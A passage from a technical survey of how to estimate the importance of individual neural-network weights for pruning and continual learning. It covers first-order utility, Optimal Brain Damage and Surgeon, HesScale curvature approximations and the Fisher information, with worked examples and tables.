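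The choice of error function determined which unit scored higher in the experiment with a rule and an exception. The scores in the previous section, which put the rule unit far ahead, used the linear error. With the squared error, the exception unit scored higher, at 0.033 against 0.029 for the rule unit. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and dominated the average. The squared-error scores therefore partly reflected which pattern the network had learned least well.

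Using the linear error requires a second backward pass, since training still needs the gradient of the squared error. The linear estimate also works only if deleting the weight doesn't move the output past the target. For example, if the target is 2, the linear estimate for w₂ is −2.0, but deleting w₂ raises the linear error by 1.0. Mozer and Smolensky's networks avoided this problem because their targets were −1 and 1, the two ends of the output range.

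The linear error still only partly solved the problem. When an output is close to the end of its range, the activation curve is flat, which also shrinks the derivative. This may be one reason why the estimated relevance of the essential input was only 0.46 in the experiment with four inputs, while its exact relevance was 5.36.

First-order utility has a similar weakness in classifiers trained on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose a logistic model predicts the correct label from a single contribution of 10. Removing that contribution would raise the loss by 0.69, but its first-order utility is only about 0.0005, because the predicted probability is so close to 1 that a small change in the weight hardly affects the loss.

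### What happens at a minimum

At a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient for every weight is zero. A weight has the same value for all samples, so its average first-order utility is that value times zero. Every weight therefore gets a score of zero, whether or not the network depends on it.

The two-weight model shows this if the answers 3 and 2 are equally common. The model then already makes the best single prediction, 2.5. The first-order utilities are 0.25 and −0.25 for w₁ and 1.0 and −1.0 for w₂, so each pair averages to zero. The true utilities average 0.125 for w₁ and 2.0 for w₂. The linear error doesn't help, because its slopes also cancel.

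Le Cun and colleagues therefore dropped the gradient term and relied on the second derivative. But real networks are rarely at an exact minimum of the loss on the data used for scoring. Reed and Marks mention networks whose training stops once their answers fall within a tolerance. *MoreauPruner* (2024) also reports that developers usually compute pruning scores for language models on a small dataset that the model was not trained on, so the gradient there need not be zero.

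Even a non-zero average may be uninformative. Suppose training adds a penalty of ½λw² for each weight to keep the weights small. Where the sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest, their slopes cancel, so g = −λw. The average first-order utility is then λw², which ranks the weights exactly as their magnitudes do. Utility was meant to improve on that ranking.

Karnin found a way to use gradients that doesn't depend on their value at the end of training. As Reed and Marks describe it, the method adds up the effect of each change to a weight while training is going on. In symbols, the estimate is

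−Σ g Δw × w_final / (w_final − w_start)

The sum gives how much the loss fell because the weight moved from its starting value, and the fraction rescales this to the weight's distance from zero. Suppose the answer is 3, and training moved w₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 and w₂ from 0.9 to 1 in small steps along a straight line. The estimates are 0.55 for w₁ and 2.2 for w₂, and the estimate for w₂ is much closer to its true utility than first-order utility is. The method fails for a weight that ends up near where it started, because the denominator approaches zero. In a stream with changing tasks, the sum would also mix the effects of old tasks with those of the current one.

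### Signed, absolute and squared averages

The most common response to cancellation is to remove the signs before averaging. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the product of gradient and activation averages to zero after training but still varies from sample to sample. If the product is normally distributed around zero, its average absolute value, which they use as their score, is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. The score therefore mainly measures how strongly the loss on individual samples depends on a feature map, in either direction. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) square the product instead.

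These choices can lead to completely different rankings, as three invented weights show.

| First-order utility on the samples | Signed average | Absolute average | Squared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every sample | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 on every tenth sample, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 in turn | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The steady weight ranks highest under the signed average, the alternating weight under the absolute average, and the weight that matters only occasionally under the squared average. Squaring may therefore suit a learner that must preserve rare abilities, but it also makes the score sensitive to a few unusual or mislabelled samples.

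Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, point out that adding up signed scores within a group of weights favours deletions that lower the loss, while adding up absolute or squared scores favours deletions that change it as little as possible. They compared 396 pruning scores and found that the way the individual values were combined had a large effect on the results.

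Molchanov and colleagues (2016) tested the two aims with exact scores, so errors in the gradient approximation could not affect the result. They pruned VGG-16 once by the signed change in loss and once by its absolute size. Removing the feature maps with the smallest absolute changes preserved accuracy better, even though the signed ranking started with maps whose removal should have lowered the loss. They attribute this to large changes adding up to instability, even when each one looks beneficial on its own.

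It also matters whether a method takes the absolute value before or after averaging over a batch. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) averages over the data first, and Lee and colleagues do the same within their batch, so samples with opposite signs can still cancel. This is a smaller problem for Lee and colleagues because their network is untrained and therefore far from a minimum.

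For squared scores, the effect of batch size has a simple formula. If a weight's first-order utility has mean μ and variance σ² over independent samples, the expected square of its average over a batch of B samples is

μ² + σ²/B

The variance contributes fully with single samples, but its contribution is divided by 256 with the batches of 256 that Molchanov and colleagues (2019) used on ImageNet. The same method can therefore rank the weights differently when the batch size changes. Keeping the samples separate requires each sample's gradient, but an ordinary backward pass over a batch adds these gradients together. A streaming learner processes one sample at a time, so it gets the individual gradients without extra work.

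Some methods also drop the weight from the product. *DADP* (Deshpande, 2026) scores each connection by its average absolute gradient over a few hundred training steps, which is first-order utility per unit of weight. This measures sensitivity to a small change in the weight rather than to its deletion, and it can give a high score to a weight that is at zero for a good reason. In the example with a third input of 4 and a weight of 0, the weight has zero utility but a gradient of −2, the largest of the three in magnitude. The disadvantage is that rescaling a unit now changes the scores.

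Signed utility scores have an advantage for protecting weights during learning that pruning studies don't show. A weight with a large negative utility makes the predictions worse, so the learner should be free to change it, but an absolute score would protect it as strongly as a helpful weight. Elsayed and Mahmood keep the signs in their utility trace, which is a running average. Mozer and Smolensky had used a similar average because they found that the derivative fluctuated strongly. Their average kept 80% of the old value at each step, while Elsayed and Mahmood tried values from 90% to 99.99% in their main experiments.

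Because it keeps the signs, a first-order trace fades once the network has settled on a solution. In the two-weight model with random answers of 3 and 2, the trace for w₂ fluctuates around zero when the weights are held fixed. Its standard deviation is about 0.23 if the trace keeps 90% of its old value at each step, and about 0.007 if it keeps 99.99%. The weight's true utility over the same samples is 2.0, all of it from the curvature that the gradient leaves out.

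## Curvature-based estimates from Optimal Brain Damage onward

Optimal Brain Damage, the 1989 pruning method of Le Cun and colleagues, scores each weight by the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. It ignores the gradient, which averages to zero at a minimum of the loss. Later methods include the gradient, compute the second derivatives more accurately, or adjust the other weights to compensate for the deletion.

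### The saliency formula

Le Cun and colleagues define the saliency of a weight as the change in training error from deleting it, which is true utility averaged over the training set. To estimate it, they expand the error for a change in all the weights at once. If weight i changes by δᵢ, the error changes by about

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and Hᵢⱼ is the Hessian entry for weights i and j. By stopping at this point, the expansion assumes that the error is nearly quadratic. If training has also reached a minimum, every gᵢ is zero and the gradient sum disappears. If the Hessian is diagonal, weights do not interact and the sum over pairs disappears. Deleting weight k means that δₖ = −wₖ, which leaves

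sₖ = ½ Hₖₖ wₖ²

The procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the lowest-scoring weights, and then retrain and repeat.

In the two-weight model, the second derivative for each weight is the square of its input, so it is 1 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. The saliencies are ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125 and ½ × 4 × 1 = 2.0. If the answers 3 and 2 are equally common, the model is at a minimum of its quadratic loss, so the saliencies equal the true utilities. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the saliencies, because multiplying a weight by ten multiplies its square by a hundred and divides its second derivative by a hundred.

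### Testing the assumptions

If the answer is always 3, the model is not at a minimum. The saliencies are still 0.125 and 2.0, but the true utilities are 0.375 and 3.0. If the answer is always 2, w₁ has a true utility of −0.125 but a saliency of +0.125. At a minimum no Hₖₖ can be negative, so the formula never gives a harmful weight a negative saliency.

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested how much this assumption matters. They deleted between 95.6% and 98.85% of the weights of three trained image networks in 140 steps, recomputing the scores at each step but not retraining, so the network was no longer at a minimum after the first step. They compared pruning by the saliency formula with pruning by magnitude, by the absolute value of first-order utility, and by the absolute value of the gradient and curvature terms together.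 The table shows the rise in training loss at each method's best setting.

| Network | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Gradient only | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, small photographs | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| PreActResNet18, small photographs | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Restoring the gradient reduced the damage by 43% on the digit network and 37% on PreActResNet18, but made almost no difference on VGG11. Using the gradient alone was nearly as good as using it with the curvature, and on the two photograph networks these two methods differed by less than the variation between runs. Retraining then removed most of the advantage. The rank correlation between the loss increase after pruning and the final error was 0.67 for the digit network, but only 0.27 and 0.20 for the other two. These results are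 consistent with the weak relation that Feng and colleagues later found for large groups of filters.

The assumption of a diagonal Hessian matters only when several weights are deleted together, because deleting one weight while the others stay fixed leaves only one nonzero δᵢ. In the two-weight model, removing both weights raises the loss by 1 more than the sum of their utilities. The difference is the interaction term that the assumption omits, H₁₂w₁w₂ = 2 × 0.5 × 1.

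The assumption of a quadratic loss fails when a weight is far from zero. For the logistic model with a single contribution of 10, adding the curvature term raises the estimated increase in loss only from about 0.0005 to 0.0027, while the true increase is 0.69. When the model is almost certain, the slope and curvature are both close to zero, and neither indicates how steeply the loss rises further away.

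Laurent and colleagues also found that the number of pruning steps had a large effect. When they deleted all the weights in one step, with no penalty on large changes, Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs. Adding a penalty of ½λw² to each score favours deleting small weights, for which the expansion is more reliable, but a very large λ turns any of these methods into magnitude pruning.

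### The digit-recognition experiment

Le Cun and colleagues tested their method on a network that read handwritten postcode digits and printed digits. It had about 100,000 connections controlled by 2,578 parameters, because many connections shared the same value. They used about 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples.

Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the training error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it too much for the curve to fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual error well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the actual error rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attribute the gap partly to interactions between parameters and partly to higher derivatives, which matter more once larger parameters are deleted. Interactions become more important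 because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of deletions. There are about 320,000 pairs among 800 deleted parameters and about 1.3 million among 1,600.

Optimal Brain Damage reports that, with retraining, about 1,500 parameters, roughly 60% of the total, could be deleted with almost no change in performance on either the training or the test set. So retraining kept the network usable well past the point where the formula stopped predicting the pre-retraining error.

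They had also used saliency charts to redesign an earlier, 10,000-parameter version of the network. Whole groups of parameters appeared dispensable in the charts, and removing the second-to-last layer halved the parameter count. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only 50% on the test set, and the network misclassified fewer test digits. Saliency predicts how deleting a parameter will affect the training loss, which here was a poor guide to how well the network classified new digits.

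### Passing second derivatives backward

Optimal Brain Damage needs only the diagonal of the Hessian, but even that is hard to compute exactly. *HesScale* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2022) cites earlier work showing that exact methods for the diagonal typically take quadratic time and that a faster exact method is unlikely to exist.

One step is easy. A weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through the sum aᵢ of the unit it leads into, so

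∂²L/∂Wᵢⱼ² = (∂²L/∂aᵢ²) · hⱼ²

where hⱼ is the activation that the weight multiplies. The difficulty is to find ∂²L/∂aᵢ² for units below the output. Applying the chain rule twice gives

∂²L/∂aᵢ² = σ′(aᵢ)² Σₖ Σₚ (∂²L/∂aₖ∂aₚ) Wₖᵢ Wₚᵢ + σ″(aᵢ) Σₖ (∂L/∂aₖ) Wₖᵢ

k and p both run over the units in the layer above, and σ′ and σ″ are the first and second derivatives of the activation function. The double sum takes the most computation. In the digit network with hidden layers of 300 and 150 units, it has 22,500 terms for each unit in the first hidden layer.

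Le Cun and colleagues keep only the terms with k = p:

∂²L/∂aᵢ² ≈ σ′(aᵢ)² Σₖ (∂²L/∂aₖ²) Wₖᵢ² + σ″(aᵢ) Σₖ (∂L/∂aₖ) Wₖᵢ

This reduces the 22,500 terms to 150. The calculation has the same form as ordinary backpropagation, with squared weights in place of weights, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a parameter that controls several connections, the method sums the second derivatives of those connections, which also leaves out the interactions between them.

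The last term contains σ″ and can be negative. Dropping it gives the Gauss-Newton approximation, which Le Cun and colleagues recommend in some cases because its estimates are never negative. With a ReLU, dropping the term makes no difference because σ″ is zero on both sides of the origin.

### HesScale and the output layer

Classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns the output sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one sum lowers the probabilities of all the other classes, so the outputs interact by design. Becker and LeCun's 1989 version of the backward rule uses the approximation in this layer too. Elsayed and Mahmood noticed that the exact value there is easy to compute. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, the second derivative for output i is

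∂²L/∂aᵢ² = qᵢ − qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. HesScale starts from these exact values and uses the approximate rule for the layers below. It also has a Gauss-Newton version, HesScaleGN.

| Method | Second derivatives at the output | Interactions between units | Curvature of activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Exact | Kept | Kept |
| Becker and LeCun's rule | Approximate | Dropped | Kept |
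| HesScale | Exact | Dropped | Kept |
| HesScaleGN | Exact | Dropped | Dropped |

HesScale's second derivatives are exact at the output but can be wrong in the layer before it. Suppose a network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so that the second derivative with respect to each logit is 0.09. If a hidden unit has a weight of 1 to both logits, changing its activation moves them equally and doesn't change the probabilities. The curvature with respect to that activation is therefore 0, but HesScale gives 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the weights are 1 and −1 instead, the correct value is 0.36, but HesScale still gives 0.18 because it squares the weights and so loses their signs.

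In practice, starting from exact values at the output layer still helps a lot. Elsayed and Mahmood compared several methods with the exact diagonal on a small classifier with three hidden layers of 16 units, using 40 random initialisations and 1,000 random examples for each. HesScale had the lowest total error, and they report that the change in the output layer alone made a large difference. Methods that estimate the diagonal from random samples remained poor even with 50 samples per example. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MNIST with layers of 32 units and got the same result. Both tests used small networks because the comparison requires computing the exact diagonal.

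An optimizer that used HesScale took about twice as long per update as Adam, and one that used HesScaleGN took about 1.25 times as long. These are averages over networks with up to 128 layers of 512 units.

Elsayed and colleagues also measured how much the approximation leaves out. For each hidden layer of a network with four layers of 128 units, they computed the full table of second derivatives with respect to the units' sums. They divided the size of its diagonal by the size of the whole table, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A ratio of 1 means no interactions, and a random table of the same dimensions has a ratio of 0.09.

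| Ratio | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Trained network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

They conclude that the tables are dominated by their diagonals before and after training. That seems too strong for the second layer, where interactions make up about 71% of the sum of squares after training (0.54 squared is 0.29). In that layer, the approximation is least accurate after training, when the network has learned something and utility matters.

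### Second-order utility

Elsayed and Mahmood keep both the gradient and the curvature. Their second-order utility is

−g w + ½ H w²

where g and H are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weight w. HesScale supplies H, so the estimate needs no extra forward passes. In the two-weight model it gives these values:

| Correct answer | Weight | First-order utility | Curvature term | Second-order utility |
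|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | w₁ | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | w₂ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | w₁ | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | w₂ | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

All four totals equal the true utilities because the loss is quadratic in each weight and the expansion has no terms above second order. The curvature term is the same for both answers, so a running average of second-order utility doesn't fall to zero when the gradients cancel. For w₂, the average settles around 2.0.

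With a ReLU, second-order utility can differ from the true increase in loss. In the version with a hidden unit, suppose w₁ is −0.5 and the correct answer is 3, so the unit's sum is 1.5. Second-order utility predicts that deleting w₂ will raise the loss by 5.0, which would be right if the unit's output fell to −0.5. The ReLU stops the output at 0, so the true increase is 3.375.

The estimate is worse for an inactive unit. If w₁ is −3, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The first and second derivatives of the loss are then zero for every weight leading into or out of the unit, so the second-order utilities of these weights are zero too. But deleting w₁ would activate the unit, raise the prediction to 2, and lower the loss from 4.5 to 0.5, so its true utility is −4. The estimate misses this improvement because gradients and curvature describe the network only near its current weights, and the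 loss doesn't start to fall until the sum rises above zero, where the ReLU bends.

### The propagation and conservation theorems

Elsayed and Mahmood prove that a network can pass utilities backward directly, from the weights leaving a unit to the weights entering it. Write f for a weight's first-order utility and s for its curvature term. For the weight from unit j to unit i,

fᵢⱼ = (σ′(aᵢ)/hᵢ) hⱼWᵢⱼ Σₖ fₖᵢ

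sᵢⱼ = ½ hⱼ²Wᵢⱼ² Σₖ [2sₖᵢ σ′(aᵢ)²/hᵢ² − (σ″(aᵢ)/hᵢ) fₖᵢ]

where k runs over the units that unit i feeds. The utility propagation theorem states that f + s is the weight's true utility under two assumptions: all interactions are zero except in the last layer, and all derivatives beyond the second are zero.

The formulas are simpler for an active ReLU unit without a bias. Each incoming weight supplies a fraction of the unit's sum. Its first-order utility is that fraction times the total first-order utility of the outgoing weights, and its curvature term is the square of that fraction times the total of their curvature terms. In the hidden-unit example, the outgoing weight v has f = 1.25 and s = 3.125. The first incoming weight supplies a fifth of the sum, so its values are 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 and 0.04 × 3.125 = 0.125. The second supplies four-fifths, so its values are 1.0 and 2.0. All four values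 are correct. If the unit is off, the formulas divide by zero, though the ordinary definition gives a utility of zero.

The conservation theorem equates the total utilities of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. It depends on the same two assumptions and on an activation function that gives zero for an input of zero. In the example, the first-order parts satisfy the theorem, but the curvature terms total 2.125 for the incoming weights and 3.125 for the outgoing weights, because the fractions add up to 1 while their squares add up to only 0.68.

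The difference comes from the interaction between the two incoming weights, which the theorem assumes to be zero. For two weights leading into the same unit, the interaction is ∂²L/∂aᵢ² times the two activations they multiply. If both activations are non-zero, the interaction is zero only when ∂²L/∂aᵢ² is zero, and then the curvature terms of both weights are zero too. For a unit with several active inputs, the assumption therefore holds only where second-order utility reduces to first-order utility. The theorem is better read as a statement about the first-order part of utility than about the full utility of weights in a real network.

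### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Damage estimates the effect of deleting a weight while all the others stay fixed, and adjusts the remaining weights only in later retraining. Hassibi and Stork instead look for the weight whose deletion increases the error least when the others can adjust at the same time. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also assumes that the network is at a minimum and that the error is quadratic, but it uses the whole Hessian.

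For a change δ in all the weights, the error rises by ½ δᵀHδ, a compact way to write the sums over single weights and pairs. Deleting weight q requires δ_q = −w_q, and the rest of δ is free. To find the best δ, they add the condition to the error with a multiplier λ:

½ δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives Hδ = −λe_q, where e_q is a list with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H, gives δ = −λH⁻¹e_q. The condition on δ_q then fixes λ as w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. The best adjustment and its cost are therefore

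δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/H_qq, and the estimated increase in error equals the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise, the estimated increase is equal to or lower than that saliency, because leaving the other weights unchanged is one of the permitted adjustments.

In the two-weight model, adjusting the remaining weight can fully compensate for deleting the other one. Suppose the correct answer is 2.5, so that the model is at a minimum. If we delete w₁, raising w₂ from 1 to 1.25 restores the prediction. If we delete w₂, raising w₁ from 0.5 to 2.5 does the same.

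The formula can't produce this result directly because the Hessian H has no inverse. Its second row, (2, 4), is twice its first, (1, 2). Raising w₁ by two units for every unit we lower w₂ leaves the prediction unchanged, so H maps all such changes to zero, and no matrix can map zero back to each of them.

Adding a second sample makes the average Hessian invertible in this example. Suppose the second sample's input is (1, 0) and its correct answer is 0.5, which the model already predicts. The average Hessian then has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1).

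| Weight deleted | Cost with the other weight fixed | Cost with adjustment | New value of the other weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.125 | 0.0625 | w₂ = 1.25 |
| w₂ | 1.0 | 0.5 | w₁ = 1.5 |

Adjusting the remaining weight halves the increase in loss from deleting either weight. When there are only two weights, adjustment always reduces both increases by the same factor, so it can't change their order. It can change the order when there are three or more, because the remaining weights can compensate for some deletions better than others.

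In larger networks, a few more samples are not enough to make the Hessian invertible. With Hassibi and Stork's formula, each sample raises the Hessian's rank by at most the number of network outputs, so the digit network, with 281,700 weights and 10 outputs, would need at least 28,170 samples. Even then, the Hessian would not be invertible, because the weights of the ReLU units can be rescaled without changing the output, which leaves some directions flat whatever the data. Hassibi and Stork make the matrix invertible by adding a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to each diagonal entry, which also slightly penalises large adjustments. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the estimated increases in error in the single-sample example are about 0.00002 and 0.00025, close to the correct value of zero.

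Optimal Brain Surgeon builds up the inverse Hessian one sample at a time, which avoids inverting a huge matrix directly. But the computation per sample and the storage both grow with the square of the number of weights. For the digit network, the inverse would have about 79 billion entries and take up over 300 gigabytes at four bytes each. The method also computes a new inverse after each deletion. These requirements rule it out for a streaming learner that must update its scores on every sample.

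### How much better it is than Optimal Brain Damage

Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained a network with nine weights to zero error and used each method to delete one weight. Each method removed a different one. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the task, and it needed no retraining. Retraining could not repair the other two. With other initial weights, the simpler methods sometimes removed the correct weight, but Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

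They attribute this to the Hessian, which was far from diagonal in every problem they examined. This doesn't contradict the measurements by Elsayed and colleagues, who looked at interactions between units' sums, because two weights leading into the same unit interact even if the units themselves don't.

In their larger experiments, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 on the three MONK's problems, which are logical classification tasks, with the same accuracy and no retraining. On NETtalk, a task of converting English text to speech sounds, they pruned a network from 5,546 weights to 1,560, retraining it once during the process, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. The method therefore works on networks with thousands of weights, but these experiments compared it with baselines other than Optimal Brain Damage, so they don't show how much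 of the benefit comes from the full Hessian.

A low score from Optimal Brain Surgeon means that the network could do without the weight after the right adjustment to its other weights, not that the weight's true utility is low. This difference matters for protecting weights because, if a learner overwrites the weight without making that adjustment, the loss still rises by the full amount, at least until later training repairs the damage.

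### Descendants for large language models

Despite its large storage requirements, Optimal Brain Surgeon is now influential in compressing language models. *OPTIMA* (2025) divides the field into methods that apply Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time and methods that, like Optimal Brain Damage, estimate the effect on the whole model.

The layer-by-layer methods replace the model's loss with the squared difference between the pruned and original layers' outputs on a set of sample inputs. *ROSE* (2026) describes this approach in SparseGPT, a widely used method from 2023. The squared difference is exactly quadratic in the weights and is at its minimum before pruning starts, so two of Hassibi and Stork's assumptions hold by construction. Each output unit's weights form a separate problem with the same Hessian, which is XXᵀ up to a constant, where X holds the layer's inputs. For a layer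 with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this shared matrix has about 17 million entries, while the full Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

Pruning different weights for different output units would normally require a different matrix inverse for each unit. SparseGPT avoids this by processing the weights in a fixed order from left to right, so it can compute the inverse information in advance. According to *MOONSHOT* (2026), the approach is practical for large models because it needs only one matrix inversion. However, *OPTIMA* states that the approach makes SparseGPT's adjustments suboptimal.

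Other recent methods use only part of the original idea. *SARATHI* (2026) uses the Hessian, computed from 128 samples, only to adjust the weights that remain after deletion, and chooses what to delete in another way. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) splits a weight matrix into components of different strengths, removes some, and adjusts the strengths of the rest to compensate.

The layer-by-layer methods all measure damage to a layer's outputs, not to the model's predictions. *OPTIMA* cites work arguing that this becomes the main limitation when a method removes a very large share of the weights. Such scores are also less suitable for ranking weights across a whole network, because equal changes in the outputs of two layers can affect the loss very differently.

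## Squared gradients and the Fisher information

Second-order utility needs a curvature estimate for every weight, which takes extra computation. Many methods avoid this by squaring the gradient, which training produces anyway. The average squared gradient equals the curvature under certain conditions on the labels used to compute the gradient, but many implementations don't meet these conditions.

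### Two averages of squared gradients

The connection with curvature requires treating the network as a probability model. For an input x, the network gives each possible answer y a probability p(y|x), and the loss is −log p(y|x). Classifiers fit this description directly. Half the squared error also fits, up to an additive constant, if the network's prediction is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1.

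The Fisher information of weight i is

Fᵢ = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) (∂ log p(y|x)/∂wᵢ)²

The sum runs over all possible answers, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it, so it does not use the correct answers in the data. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, and the values Fᵢ form its diagonal.

The empirical Fisher uses the observed answers instead:

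F̂ᵢ = average over samples (x, y) of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂wᵢ)²

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading. The empirical Fisher uses labels from the data, not from the model, so it is not a finite-sample estimate of the Fisher information. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, and some machine-learning papers call both quantities "the Fisher".

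### Why the Fisher information equals expected curvature

Write p for the probability of one particular label, and p′ and p″ for its first and second derivatives with respect to one weight. Differentiating the loss twice gives

−(log p)″ = (p′/p)² − p″/p

The left side is the curvature of the loss for that label, and (p′/p)² is the squared gradient. If we average both sides over all labels, weighting each by p, the last term becomes the sum of p″, which is the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 1, so this second derivative is zero, and the average squared gradient equals the average curvature.

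With observed labels, this average is weighted by the frequencies q in the data, and the last term becomes the sum of q p″/p. This sum is zero if q equals p, but not in general.

The one-weight logistic model from the first section gives the correct label a probability of 0.731, and its curvature is 0.197. The squared gradient is 0.072 if the label is 1 and 0.534 if the label is 0. Averaging these, weighted by the model's probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, gives 0.197, which matches the curvature as expected from the derivation. The empirical Fisher uses only the observed label, 1, so it is 0.072, a little more than a third of the curvature.

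The derivation concerns curvature averaged over labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution, which can differ from the curvature for the observed labels. Kunstner and colleagues show that for the usual losses the Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton approximation, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. The omitted part shrinks to zero as the fit becomes perfect. In a plain ReLU network, its diagonal is always zero except at points where a ReLU's slope changes.

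### From squared gradients to saliency

Putting the Fisher information in place of the second derivative in Le Cun and colleagues' formula gives

sᵢ ≈ ½ Fᵢ wᵢ²

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues derived this score for pruning in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018), using the empirical Fisher in place of Fᵢ. Their version is half the average square of a weight's first-order utility on single samples, so it ranks weights exactly as the squared average in the third section does. In their experiments, it performed about as well as Molchanov and colleagues' absolute score from 2016.

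Theis and colleagues left out the gradient term and report that including it made pruning worse, but Laurent and colleagues found that including it helped. One possible reason is that Theis and colleagues kept training the network between deletions, which would have kept it closer to a minimum.

In the two-weight model, the gradient for each weight is −e times its input, where e is the shortfall. If the answers followed the model's distribution, e would have mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared gradient would then equal the squared input, so the Fisher diagonal is (1, 4), the same as the second derivatives. If the observed answer is 3, however, the shortfall is 0.5 and the squared gradients are 0.25 and 1.

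| Correct answer | True utility of w₁, w₂ | Estimate from the Fisher | Estimate from the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375, 3.0 | 0.125, 2.0 | 0.031, 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.125, 2.0 | 0.125, 2.0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.125, 1.0 | 0.125, 2.0 | 0.031, 0.5 |
| 3 and 2 equally often | 0.125, 2.0 | 0.125, 2.0 | 0.031, 0.5 |

When the answer is 2.5, the model fits perfectly, so the gradient and the empirical Fisher are both zero, even though removing either weight would increase the loss. The Fisher estimate of that increase is exact. When the answer is always 3 or always 2, the Fisher estimate is off by the gradient term, as is the saliency formula.

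For a weight with contribution c, true utility in this model is ec + ½c². First-order utility is the ec term, and the Fisher estimate is the ½c² term. The empirical Fisher gives ½e²c², which equals ½c² on average only if the squared shortfall, e², averages 1. In the last row of the table e² averages 0.25, so the empirical Fisher estimates are a quarter of what they should be, even though the model is at a minimum.

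Theis and colleagues also give a derivation that doesn't assume the model fits the data well. They measure how far pruning moves the model's predicted distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a small change in a weight, this divergence is approximately half the Fisher information times the squared change. The approximation is exact in the two-weight model, where removing the weights moves the predictions by 0.5 and 2 and gives divergences of 0.125 and 2.0, whatever the correct answer is. The Fisher estimate therefore measures how much a weight affects the model's predictions, including wrong ones. That may be suitable when the aim is to preserve existing behaviour, but it can't identify a weight that makes predictions worse.

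Both estimates also require the loss to be a true negative log-probability. Doubling the loss doubles every utility but quadruples every squared gradient. This changes how strongly a method protects the weights, but not their ranking.

### What observed labels do to the scores

The empirical Fisher multiplies each sample's contribution by the squared error on that sample, so a method cannot correct it with one constant. The scores therefore depend mostly on the samples that the model fits badly.

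Suppose there are two samples, and the two-weight model's prediction is off by 0.1 for the input (3, 0) and by 1 for the input (0, 1). The Fisher diagonal is (4.5, 0.5), so the loss is more sensitive to w₁. The empirical Fisher is (0.045, 0.5), which reverses the order of the weights because the model already fits the first sample well.

Classifiers have the same problem. If a logistic model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the sample adds 0.0099 times the squared input to the Fisher but only 0.0001 times the squared input to the empirical Fisher. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that a sample's contribution to the empirical Fisher shrinks with the square of its remaining error, although later training can still make the network forget that sample. Wiest corrects this by dividing out the size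 of each sample's error.

Neither the Fisher estimate nor the empirical Fisher estimate is accurate for a large change in the weights. For the logistic model with a single contribution of 10, the true increase in loss is 0.69, but the Fisher estimate is 0.0023 and the empirical estimate is about 0.0000001.

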